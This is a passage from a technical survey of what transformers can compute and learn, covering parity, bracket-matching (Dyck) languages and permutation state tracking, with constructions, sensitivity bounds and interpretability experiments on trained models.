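The second layer only has to compute whether the flag is at an odd position. At the start token, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even ones. The model subtracts the second head's average from the first's. Here are the numbers for the string 11010, with three 1s and n = 6.

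| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight, first head | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Weight, second head | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The difference is about 0.042. It is positive, so the model answers "odd", with a probability of 51.1%. For any even n, the difference is

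$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\, \frac{2 \tanh c}{n^2},$$

where c sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions (c = 1 in the table). At n = 1,000, the probability of the correct answer is only about 50.00004%. Chiang and Cholak ran the model on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found perfect accuracy, with a cross-entropy that approached its worst value.

This version is consistent with Hahn's bound. To raise the model's confidence, Chiang and Cholak added layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{variance} + \epsilon}$. Their last layer produces the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). With ε = 0, normalization stretches this vector to a fixed length however small s is, so the model can reach any level of confidence at every input length. Hahn's bound does not rule this out because its proof assumes that each operation is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that it magnifies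 differences by at most a fixed factor. Layer normalization with ε = 0 can magnify small differences without limit.

Real models cannot use this workaround, since every implementation Strobl and colleagues know of sets ε above zero. If s is 0.0000015 in a vector of 18 numbers, normalization turns it into 3 when ε = 0, but into only about 0.0005 with the common choice of ε = 0.00001.

The position code i/n is also unrealistic, because the final length is unknown while a model is generating text. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes both assumptions with a four-layer construction that uses softmax attention, has no layer normalization, and works when each position can attend only to earlier ones.

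They also proved that any mechanism that computes parity at every length must use at least two layers. Their proof uses sensitivity, because the communication argument against one-layer induction heads does not work for parity, where Alice would need to send only one bit, the parity of her own tokens. In a single layer, each number that a head outputs is a ratio of two sums to which every bit contributes separately. Anything a fixed network computes from a fixed number of such ratios has an average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, while parity has an average sensitivity of n.

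### Why training misses the solution

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same layers, heads and position codes as their construction. None learned parity under any settings they tried. To see why, they varied only the weight that computes k/n in the finished construction. The loss oscillated rapidly as they moved this weight away from its correct value of 1.

In the construction, raising this weight by 0.2% for a string with 500 1s moves the flag from position 500 to position 501, which makes the model's answer wrong. Raising it by 0.4% moves the flag to position 502, and the answer is right again. This makes parity hard to learn, because gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which here gives almost no information about where the solution is.

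Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer for a highly sensitive function has this problem, whatever its mechanism. They measure sharpness, the average squared change in the output $T_\theta(x)$ when all the weights θ shift by a small distance ρ in a random direction Δ:

$$R_{\rho,n}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho}\, \big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

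For a transformer with L layers, vectors of d > 12L numbers and outputs of +1 or −1, they show that

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\; \liminf_{n \to \infty}\; R_{\rho,n}(\theta) \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{as_n(T_\theta)}{n} \;-\; L\, e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

The last term is tiny in wide models. For parity, the right-hand side is then close to 1, the error of a model that outputs 0 (halfway between the two answers) on every string. For majority, $as_n/n$ shrinks to zero, so the theorem predicts no sharpness.

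Any shift in the weights, however small, does serious damage once the strings are long enough, but at any fixed length, a small enough shift may do no harm.

The proof shows that a transformer needs either large weights or strong amplification by layer normalization to stay sensitive on long strings. Strong amplification requires a vector with almost no variance, and a random change to the weights usually adds variance. Weights that work well on long strings are therefore isolated points, surrounded by weights that compute much less sensitive functions.

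Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on strings of one fixed length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starting points for each length. They counted only runs that fit the function. On parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. On majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss fell suddenly, and sharpness jumped at the same moment.

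Hahn and Rofin also tested what the bias does when the training data don't determine the whole function. They chose random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the models' answers had lower average sensitivity than the true functions, and the gap was larger for smaller training sets. New transformers trained on all 1,024 of a model's answers reached flatter minima than transformers trained on the true function.

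### Writing the running parity

Parity becomes easy if the model writes intermediate steps. For 11010, it can write the running parity after each bit, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Each running parity depends only on the previous one and the next input bit, so the sensitivity of a step stays constant as the string grows. When Hahn and Rofin trained a model this way, sharpness remained low even at lengths of about 300.

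Circuit complexity does not explain this benefit, since parity is in TC0. The written steps help the model learn parity, so the improvement does not show that the architecture could not compute it without them.

### How far the bias reaches

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, strengthened the result by looking at individual strings. With ε = 0 and randomly chosen weights, a transformer has, with probability 1, at least

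$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length. Parity has none. The weights that compute it at all lengths with a fixed margin of confidence therefore have zero volume, and a random starting point will almost surely miss them.

The same theorem covers the function that returns the first bit, since its sensitivity is never zero either, yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn that function reliably at moderate lengths. With the dimensions of GPT-2 small, the exponent is about 27. At 100 bits the formula would require 10⁵⁴ strings of sensitivity zero, but only about 10³⁰ strings exist, so the theorem cannot apply at that length. Calling parity "provably unlearnable" on this basis would be misleading for any particular short length. The experiments are better evidence there, since models reached the right sensitivities when trained on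 majority and on the first bit, but not when trained on parity.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories, several of which class parity as hard because transformers supposedly cannot express it. The transformers in the study did fail at parity, as those theories predicted, but they also failed to fit the training data. Expressivity is not the obstacle on a fixed set of short strings, so it does not explain that failure.

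The training data also matters in ways that none of these theorems describe. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a GPT-style model trained for 10,000 steps on fresh samples failed on parities of more than ten bits, and training repeatedly on smaller data sets worked better. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) reports that a transformer needed about 1,100 examples to learn a parity rule, while a convolutional network needed about 350. In one run, the transformer learned abruptly, later lost accuracy and then recovered. One would expect such instability near a sharp minimum.

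### What successful models do inside

Few researchers have looked inside transformers that succeed at parity, and the best evidence comes from simplified models. The Chiang and Cholak construction suggests one possible mechanism, in which a head counts the 1s and later parts determine whether the count is odd. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes an earlier construction of this type, where the feed-forward block memorizes which counts are odd, so the model would fail on any count it had not memorized.

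*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a different mechanism, which a four-layer model learned when trained to find the parity of 16 hidden bits among 30. The model first learned with written steps that combined the bits in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. Training then removed the written steps in stages. The loss rose briefly at each stage, then fell, and the final model was 100% accurate without them. In each layer, attention concentrated on the two values that each node of the tree combines.

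The written steps had already given the model that tree, so the experiment does not show what it would have learned without them. It does show that a researcher guided by the published construction would have looked for a count and a flag that this model did not need. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a one-layer model can also move written parity steps into a single pass, but that model's activation function already computes parity, outputting 0 on even whole numbers and 1 on odd ones, so the attention layer only has to count.

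Probing and patching could distinguish these mechanisms in an ordinary transformer. A counting model must represent the total number of 1s, whereas a tree needs only the parity of each group. Replacing a group that has no 1s with one that has two should therefore raise the counting model's total by two but leave the tree's value for that group unchanged. Distinguishing the mechanisms would also help with permutation tasks, where models sometimes use parity as a partial answer.

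Before starting that search, a researcher can use the sensitivity result to test any explanation that requires the model's answer to depend on every token of a long input within one forward pass. The test is to flip single tokens and see how often the answer changes. If it rarely changes, the model is computing something less sensitive than the explanation requires. If it usually changes, the trade-off that Hahn and Rofin proved suggests that the model has unusually large weights or strong amplification in layer normalization, both of which are easy to measure.

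## Matching brackets: many mechanisms that fit the same bound

Training rarely finds any of the ways a transformer could compute parity, but it finds many ways to match brackets. Models that behave alike on bracket matching can use quite different internal mechanisms.

A string of brackets is balanced if its brackets pair up, each opening bracket with a later closing bracket of the same type, and no two pairs cross. The string [()] is balanced, but ([)] is not. The set of balanced strings with k bracket types is called Dyck-k. These languages are a standard test of hierarchical structure because simple operations can turn them into any context-free language, the class that linguists and programmers use to describe nested syntax. The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and Dyck-(k, D) contains only the strings in Dyck-k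 whose depth never exceeds D. Limiting the depth is realistic, since people rarely nest clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep.

With one type of bracket, a counter is enough to check that the brackets match. It goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, and it must never fall below zero and must end at zero. With several types, the textbook algorithm uses a stack, which is a list where each opening bracket is added to the top and each closing bracket removes the top one. After ([(), the stack holds ( and [, so the only closing bracket that can come next is ]. This algorithm influenced what researchers looked for inside transformers.

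### Which versions are out of reach

Hahn's theorem shows that hard attention cannot recognize Dyck-1, just as it cannot compute parity. The proof fixes the first fifth of the string as opening brackets and the last fifth as closing ones, then fixes a few more tokens, as in the parity proof, until the output no longer depends on some of the remaining tokens. Flipping one of those tokens in a balanced string unbalances it but leaves the output unchanged. These strings are at least n/5 deep, so the proof does not cover bounded depth.

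The results for softmax attention, which Strobl and colleagues survey, depend on finer assumptions.

| Language | Transformer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One type, any depth | Hard attention | Impossible |
| One type, any depth | Softmax, no position codes | Possible |
| Two types, any depth | Softmax, every operation magnifies differences by at most a fixed factor | Cannot generate the language with vanishing error |
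| Several types, any depth | Softmax and hard attention, position codes that include n | Possible |
| Several types, depth at most D | Hard attention, D + 1 layers | Possible |
| Several types, depth at most D | Softmax and hard attention, two layers | Possible |

The third and fourth rows are consistent because the construction behind the fourth uses layer normalization to avoid that limit, as one of the parity constructions does. All of these languages are in TC0, so the general bound on a single forward pass does not rule out any of them.

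### Two constructions for bounded depth

Yao, Peng and colleagues gave both constructions for bounded depth in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021). The one with D + 1 layers matches pairs from the inside out. In each layer before the last, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on each side, and the feed-forward block marks a neighboring pair as matched, or as an error if the types differ. In ([]), the first layer matches the square brackets and the second matches the round ones. The last layer checks that no errors or unmatched brackets remain.

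The two-layer construction reads from left to right, as a language model does. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all tokens so far and averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. At position i this gives the depth $d_i$ divided by i. The feed-forward block, with the help of layer normalization, cancels the division and stores the depth as a point on a circle:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \big(\cos\theta(d_i),\, \sin\theta(d_i)\big), \qquad \theta(d) = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}$$

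Two such points have a dot product of 1 if the depths are equal and less than $1 - 1/(10D^2)$ if they differ. In the second layer, the score between the current position i and an earlier position j is

$$20D^2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j + 2\,o_j + j/n,$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The three terms favor equal depth, opening brackets and recent positions. After ([], the depth is 1, so the head attends to (, the most recent opening bracket at depth 1, and the next closing bracket must be ). This head always finds the bracket that a stack would have on top, yet the network has no stack. It counts, then does one lookup.

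Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings with eight bracket types nested up to ten deep. Models with at least two layers and a position code proportional to the token's position stayed nearly perfect on strings twice as long as those in training, but models with either of the two standard position codes did not.

### Stack-like attention

Evidence about mechanism had come a year earlier. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. They called a model compatible with a stack on a given string if, at every closing bracket, the strongest attention of at least one second-layer head fell on the last unmatched opening bracket. (They left out closing brackets that complete a clause.)

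A model whose input began with a start symbol was perfectly compatible at the training lengths. On longer strings, its compatibility and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of about 0.9 or more. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the network works much like a stack machine, and Yao and colleagues later proposed their two-layer construction as the explanation.

The same experiment contains a counterexample. A model without the start symbol had almost no compatibility on strings of 40 to 50 brackets but solved them nearly perfectly, so it must have matched brackets in these strings by some method that the attention test could not detect. It did much worse on strings of 76 to 100 brackets, getting 15% right, compared with 93% for the model with the start symbol.

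### The balance condition

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, worked out how many such methods there are. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each position its bracket type and depth and nothing else. Suppose the model has just read a closing bracket q. Apart from a common scale, which layer normalization removes, each earlier bracket x contributes $e^{s(q,x)}V(x)$ to the second layer's attention output, where s is the attention score and V is the value with its mean subtracted. A matched pair has no bearing on what comes next, so the contributions of an opening bracket x and its partner $\bar{x}$ should cancel:

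$$e^{s(q,x)}\,V(x) + e^{s(q,\bar{x})}\,V(\bar{x}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

The values do not depend on q, so the equation can hold for every q only if the difference $s(q,x) - s(q,\bar{x})$ is the same for every q, which is the balance condition.

Wen and colleagues proved that a model of this kind must satisfy the condition to predict optimally at every length. If one pair's contributions don't cancel, inserting that pair many times makes the remainder outweigh everything else. The prediction then no longer depends on which bracket is still open, so it is sometimes wrong. Conversely, they proved that if the first layer's codes are linearly independent, any attention scores that satisfy the condition can be used in an optimal model, given suitable values and a large enough feed-forward block.

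The condition limits only the differences between scores, so many solutions satisfy it, including a model that attends equally to every token. In this model, each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, and each closing bracket's vector is the negative of its partner's. After `([()`, the last pair cancels, and the sum contains one vector for the outer `(` and one for `[`. The attention output therefore holds the contents of the whole stack, and the feed-forward block picks out the deepest bracket. The attention pattern is uniform, as it would be in a model that computed majority.

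We cannot identify the algorithm from an attention pattern alone, because the values and the feed-forward block can compensate for almost any pattern. A pattern that looks meaningful may also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to output each bracket unchanged, which requires no attention, and still found heads that clearly attended to closing brackets or to brackets of one type.

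Single weight matrices are no better as evidence. Given any two transformers and a sufficiently large random one, it is possible with high probability to delete connections from the random network in two ways, so that each version approximates one of the two targets but any one chosen matrix is identical in both. This theorem is about pruned random networks and does not show that trained matrices are uninformative. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one part at a time, but accept that analyzing a whole circuit can still succeed.

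### What training selects

To see which of these solutions training finds, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, single-head models on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with two bracket types nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. Across models trained from 40 random starting points, the squared difference between attention patterns on one 16-bracket string averaged 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

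When they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, as the theorem assumes, the average fell to 0.24 for one choice of codes. The theorem permits a wide range of solutions in this setting, but training from different starting points produced nearly the same one. Changing the codes or the learning rate changed the pattern. The theorem doesn't determine how much mechanisms vary in practice, so that has to be measured.

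A second theorem extends the balance condition to nearly optimal models. With the bracket types, depth and probabilities used in these experiments, it applies only to strings of more than 32 tokens and requires a loss below about 10⁻⁴⁰, far below what any trained model achieves.

Models that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing predictions when matched pairs are placed in front of a string. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. So a property that every ideal solution shares can help predict generalization without identifying the mechanism.

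### A counting program

Huang and colleagues, whose method for decompiling transformers appeared earlier, extracted a complete algorithm from a model trained on one bracket type with depth at most four. The program has four lines. It averages all tokens so far with equal weight, which gives the fractions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. An element-wise operation then applies thresholds:

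- another opening bracket may follow if #open − #close < 4 · #start
- a closing bracket may follow if #open > #close
- the string may end if #open = #close

The last two lines turn the results into predictions. They use the start marker's fraction of the string as the unit for measuring depth. After a start marker and four opening brackets, the marker makes up 1/5 of the string, opening brackets 4/5, and closing brackets none. The difference between the opening and closing fractions is therefore 4/5, or four times the marker's fraction, so the string has reached its maximum depth. Without a marker, ( and (( would give the same average, and Wen and colleagues point out that their equal-attention model fails for this reason. The start symbol in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment may also have helped by making counts readable, though they interpreted it as a sign for an empty stack.

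The program contains no stack, but with one bracket type a stack would hold only identical symbols, so its height would determine its entire contents. The result therefore does not show what models do with several bracket types.

It does show that inferring a mechanism from a task's complexity class is risky. Bounded-depth bracket languages are in AC0, and hard attention can recognize them without computing any averages. A researcher who looked only for mechanisms of that kind would have missed this one, which uses softmax attention to count.

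The programs for depths 2 and 12 also count, but their attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights, and their later steps are more complicated. The thresholds can easily compensate for the different weights, for example by counting each closing bracket twice if opening brackets receive twice the weight.

### Closing brackets in code

Language models trained on ordinary text and code appear to contain several bracket mechanisms at once. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven models from 2023 or earlier, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was a line of code with one to four open brackets before a three-digit number, and the model had to supply all the closing brackets as a single token. Every model got all the prompts with one or two open brackets right. Most did poorly with three or four, and the four GPT-2 models got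 every prompt with four open brackets wrong.

To find the cause, the researchers multiplied each component's output by the model's output matrix, which shows how much the component raises the score of each closing token. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 34 favored the right token at least 70% of the time for some number of brackets, but only one did so for all four numbers. That head was nearly 100% accurate, while the full model averaged 96%. It attended mainly to the first function name with an open bracket. Because a token cannot attend to later tokens, the information stored at that name cannot reflect the calls after it, so this attention pattern does not explain how the head distinguishes three brackets from four.

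Rai and colleagues concluded that errors occur when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from zero to about 100%. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100% on four brackets.

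These results show that the heads carry the right answer, but not that they get it by counting. The test prompts differed from the prompts used to select the heads only in the three-digit number, so a head could succeed by recognizing four fixed patterns.

### What a bound can still contribute

The same experiments include a small impossibility result that does rule out a mechanism. A feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient m that depends on the input. This changes the score of token t by $m\,(v \cdot u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the token's output vector. The token with the largest $v \cdot u_t$ gains most when m is positive, and the token with the smallest gains most when m is negative. One neuron can therefore favor the right token for at most two of the four bracket counts, whatever its weights. Rai and colleagues found no neuron that did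 so for more than two. Researchers therefore don't need to search for a single neuron that explains how the model selects among all four tokens.

The proofs rule out much less for whole models. They are consistent with a lookup by depth, a sum in which matched pairs cancel, and, when there is only one bracket type, a simple count. One test based on the balance condition is to insert matched pairs and check that the prediction stays the same, but every correct mechanism passes it, so it can't show which one a model uses.

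Telling the mechanisms apart requires an intervention that affects them differently. After `([()`, the correct closing bracket is `]`, and changing the outermost bracket to `[` doesn't alter that. In the lookup construction by Yao and colleagues, the second-layer head attends only to the inner `[`, so its output stays the same. In the equal-attention model, the output changes because it includes every open bracket. The theorems help in designing this experiment because they describe the candidate mechanisms precisely enough to show where their internal signals differ.

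## Tracking state by composing permutations

A model tracking a sequence of shuffles must account for every shuffle, because each one affects the final order, whereas a model matching brackets can discard a pair once it is closed.

Suppose five objects lie in the order A B C D E. We can write a shuffle as five digits, which give the new places of the first through fifth objects in turn. The shuffle 42315 sends the first object to place 4 and the fourth to place 1, which gives D B C A E. Applying 12534 next moves the objects now in places 3, 4 and 5 to places 5, 3 and 4, which gives D B A E C. The single shuffle 32514 has the same effect as these two in a row, and finding it means composing the two permutations. Applying the two shuffles in the opposite order gives E B D A C, so a model cannot get the answer just by counting how often each shuffle occurs.

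*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) used this task to study how language models keep track of a changing situation, such as a game or a running program. After reading each permutation in a sequence, the models predict the combined permutation so far.

### Why five objects are harder than three

A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in sequence gives an operation that is also in the set. Barrington showed that composing shuffles of five objects is NC1-complete, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that this result extends to every finite non-solvable group.

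Barrington's proof turns a circuit into a sequence of shuffles. The shuffle that changes nothing represents "no", and a shuffle that moves all five objects around in a cycle represents "yes". If x and y represent the two inputs of an AND gate, the gate becomes

$$x\; y\; x^{-1}\; y^{-1},$$

which does x, does y, undoes x and undoes y. If either x or y changes nothing, everything cancels and the result is "no". If both are suitably chosen cycles, the result is another cycle of all five objects, which means "yes". A NOT gate needs only some extra fixed shuffles, which merge into their neighbors. Each level of the circuit makes the sequence at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes at most $4^d$ shuffles. In NC1, d is at most about $c \log_2 n$, and $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ is a polynomial. Composing shuffles is therefore at least as hard as any problem in NC1.

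With three objects, the trick fails. Whatever x and y are, $x\,y\,x^{-1}y^{-1}$ either rotates all three objects or leaves them unchanged. The order of rotations doesn't affect the result, so using two of them as inputs to the next AND gate always gives "no". A group is solvable if repeating this construction eventually leaves only the permutation that changes nothing. The group of all permutations of n objects is solvable exactly when n is four or less.

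For three objects there is a method whose depth does not depend on the number of shuffles, which Li and colleagues sketch in an appendix. Every shuffle of three objects is a rotation by r places (0, 1 or 2) followed by e swaps of the last two places (0 or 1). A swap reverses the effect of later rotations. For example, rotating A B C one place to the right gives C A B, swapping the last two gives C B A, and rotating right again gives A C B. The two rotations have cancelled, leaving only the swap. A sequence of n shuffles is therefore equivalent to R places of rotation followed by E swaps, where

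$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \bmod 2, \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (-1)^{e_1 + \cdots + e_{i-1}}\, r_i \bmod 3.$$

This takes two rounds of counting. In the first, the model computes at each position whether the number of earlier swaps is odd, which determines the sign of that position's rotation. In the second, a head adds up the signed rotations.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) relates this distinction to code. Updating a variable from its own value, as in x = x + 5, gives a solvable problem. Copying or swapping variables, as in (x, y) = (y, x), can give a non-solvable one. If TC0 differs from NC1, transformers with logarithmic precision cannot track the non-solvable kind at every length. The paper also proves that with averaging hard attention they can track every solvable problem.

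### Shortcuts for automata

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied the more general problem of simulating an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Each input $\sigma_t$ changes the state according to a fixed rule, $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$. Examples include the two-state machine for parity and the 120-state machine that tracks the order of five objects. A network that applies one input per layer needs T layers for T inputs. Liu and colleagues called a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T, and they looked for shortcuts of moderate width, since a wide enough network could memorize every sequence.

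They proved that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with log T. The shortcut works because the network can compose the inputs' effects before it has computed the state they will act on. Composition is associative, so $a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$, and different positions can compose different stretches of the input at the same time. In the pseudocode below, `x * y` means x followed by y.

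```
for every position t:  h[t] = a[t]
for layer l = 1, 2, ..., until 2^l >= T:
    for every position t, all at once:
        if t >= 2^(l-1):  new[t] = h[t - 2^(l-1)] * h[t]
        else:             new[t] = h[t]
    h = new
```

This is an associative scan. With eight inputs, $a_0$ to $a_7$, it takes three layers. The table lists which inputs each position has combined.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
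|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 | 0–5 | 0–6 | 0–7 |

In each layer, an attention head retrieves the product from an earlier position and the feed-forward block composes it with the current one. For five objects, 125 neurons are enough, one for each choice of places i, j and k. Each neuron activates only if the earlier product sends place i to place j and the current product sends place j to place k. Each layer doubles the number of inputs a product covers, so a sequence of 100 inputs takes seven layers, since $2^7 = 128$.

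For solvable automata, Liu and colleagues proved that the depth need not grow with T. Their construction uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks such an automaton down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. The depth then depends only on the number of states, although the width can grow exponentially or faster with that number. Some automata need far fewer layers than this general construction uses. For example, two layers can track a walker who moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end, however long the line or the walk. For non-solvable automata, a constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width would imply that TC0 equals NC1. When Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on many automata, the models learned shortcuts but did poorly on sequences longer than those in training.

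The log-depth construction is an imperfect description of a real transformer because it uses different weights for each input length, has no residual connections and needs unusual position codes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes all three limitations with a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, about log n times for n inputs. By the paper's figures, 32 layers can simulate any automaton on up to 107 inputs and 80 layers on up to 440,000, so each doubling of the length takes four more layers. At that rate, a 12-layer model could not handle even four inputs. Although the proof shows what a single set of weights can do, the simpler scan is a more plausible description of how a 12-layer model handles 100 inputs.

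### Signatures of four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues took three candidate algorithms from earlier work and added one of their own, then worked out what probing and patching should reveal for each. The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer. The parallel algorithm uses a constant number of layers, like the counting method for three objects. The associative algorithm is the scan. The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the combined permutation (whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps), then uses a scan to find the rest.

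At each layer, one linear probe predicts the combined permutation and another predicts its parity.

| Algorithm | Sequences of up to T inputs solved by layer l | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | A fraction l/T | No earlier than the full answer |
| Parallel | All, from some fixed layer on | All, from a fixed layer on |
| Associative | A fraction 2^l/T | No earlier than the full answer |
| Parity-associative | A fraction 2^l/T | All, from an early layer on |

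The patching experiment changes the first permutation, which changes the final answer. It then restores the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to some cutoff, and tests whether the original answer returns. In the eight-input scan, the information about $a_0$ that matters for the last position is at position 1 after the first layer, position 3 after the second and position 7 after the third. The number of positions that must be restored therefore doubles with each layer. In the sequential algorithm, it grows by one per layer. In the parallel algorithm, the last position already has the answer after a fixed number of layers, so restoring earlier positions no longer has any effect.

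When the original and changed sequences have the same parity, restoration in the parity-associative algorithm looks like it does in the scan. When their parities differ, restoring earlier positions after the parity step recovers everything about the original answer except its parity.

### The mechanisms in trained models

The main experiments used Pythia-160M, an open 12-layer language model. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-2 and several larger models, some pretrained on text and others with random initial weights. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects and another million of five, and trained on 90% of each.

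Every model analyzed in detail matched either the associative algorithm or the parity-associative algorithm. Sometimes two training runs that differed only in the order of the training data produced models that matched different algorithms.

In both groups, the accuracy of the probe for the full permutation rose roughly exponentially with depth. The parity probe succeeded in early layers of the parity-associative models, but in associative models it succeeded only in the last layer or not at all. Patching and probing always classified a model the same way. In the parity-associative models, restoring activations in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted.

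The models' errors and attention patterns gave further evidence. On sequences longer than those in training, parity-associative models still got the parity right after they began getting the full permutation wrong, while in associative models both failed at the same length. Some early heads in parity-associative models attended mostly to odd permutations, as a head that counts them would. In one parity-associative model for three objects, the clearest of these heads favored odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the closest match in an associative model. Attention in the associative models formed a rough tree, with larger gaps between positions in later layers.

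Li and colleagues point out that a model must show these signatures if it runs the corresponding algorithm, but that other algorithms could produce them too. The evidence for the associative algorithm is strong because several measurements agree. The evidence for the second stage of the parity-associative algorithm is weaker. In their pseudocode, they deliberately leave unspecified how the model combines the remaining information once it has computed the parity, and they suspect it uses a fragile method based partly on memorization.

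Pretraining affected which mechanism a model learned, but size had little effect. Pythia models usually learned the associative mechanism if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not, while GPT-2 models were split about evenly whether or not they had been pretrained. Training a model on parity first led it to learn the parity-associative mechanism, while training it first to predict the next token in artificial documents whose words were permutations led it to learn the associative one.

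### What the bounds did not decide

Theorists had proposed the associative scan before anyone found it in these models, which gave the experimenters a precise hypothesis to test. But the complexity bounds had little to do with which mechanism the models learned.

A constant-depth counting method can compose permutations of three objects. No constant-depth method exists for five objects unless TC0 equals NC1. Li and colleagues nevertheless found the same two mechanisms in three-object models as in five-object models. No model used the full counting method, though a researcher guided by complexity classes would have expected it in the three-object models. Parity-associative models used half of it, computing E in a few early layers, but they computed the rest with a scan.

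The difficulty of learning parity can't be the only reason these models failed to learn the second round of counting, because they found the parity of sequences of 100 permutations. They probably managed that because they had to give an answer after every permutation, so they could learn the individual steps from the short sequences at the start.

For five objects, the asymptotic bound rules nothing out at this length. A scan of 100 inputs takes seven layers, and the models had 12. The models also did not have to combine permutations in pairs. A feed-forward block can compose three permutations of five objects with 625 neurons, one for each path from one place to another through two intermediate places, and the blocks in Pythia-160M have 3,072. Combining three stretches per layer would cover 100 inputs in five layers, since $3^5 = 243$. The length over which the probes succeed would then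 triple with each layer instead of doubling, and "roughly exponential" growth does not clearly distinguish the two. No theorem requires the doubling algorithm at this size, so its discovery is a finding about training.

The models' accuracy is enough to rule out the purely sequential algorithm, without probes or a conjecture about circuits. A 12-layer model that composed one permutation per layer could compose only about 12, but these models were accurate on about 100.

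### Transformers that identify only a class of states

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that smaller transformers often stop at a partial answer. Most of their models had four layers and vectors of 256 numbers. They trained the models on sequences of 100 elements from various groups, again requiring an answer after every element.

One of these groups, A4, contains the 12 even permutations of four objects. There are three ways to split four objects into two pairs, and each permutation in A4 shifts these splits around a cycle by 0, 1 or 2 steps. The order of the shifts doesn't affect their total, so a model can find the total by counting. The total determines which of three classes, each with four permutations, contains the answer. Over positions 17 to 100, one transformer's answer was in the right class 99.96% of the time but was the right permutation only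 24.98% of the time. It assigned nearly equal probabilities to the four permutations in the class.

Each of these classes is a coset. A subgroup H is a group inside the larger group, and its cosets divide the larger group into classes of equal size, one of which is H itself. In A4, H contains the four permutations that leave all three splits in place. A model that identifies the right coset and then guesses among its f members should pick the correct one with probability 1/f, and the measurements match this closely.

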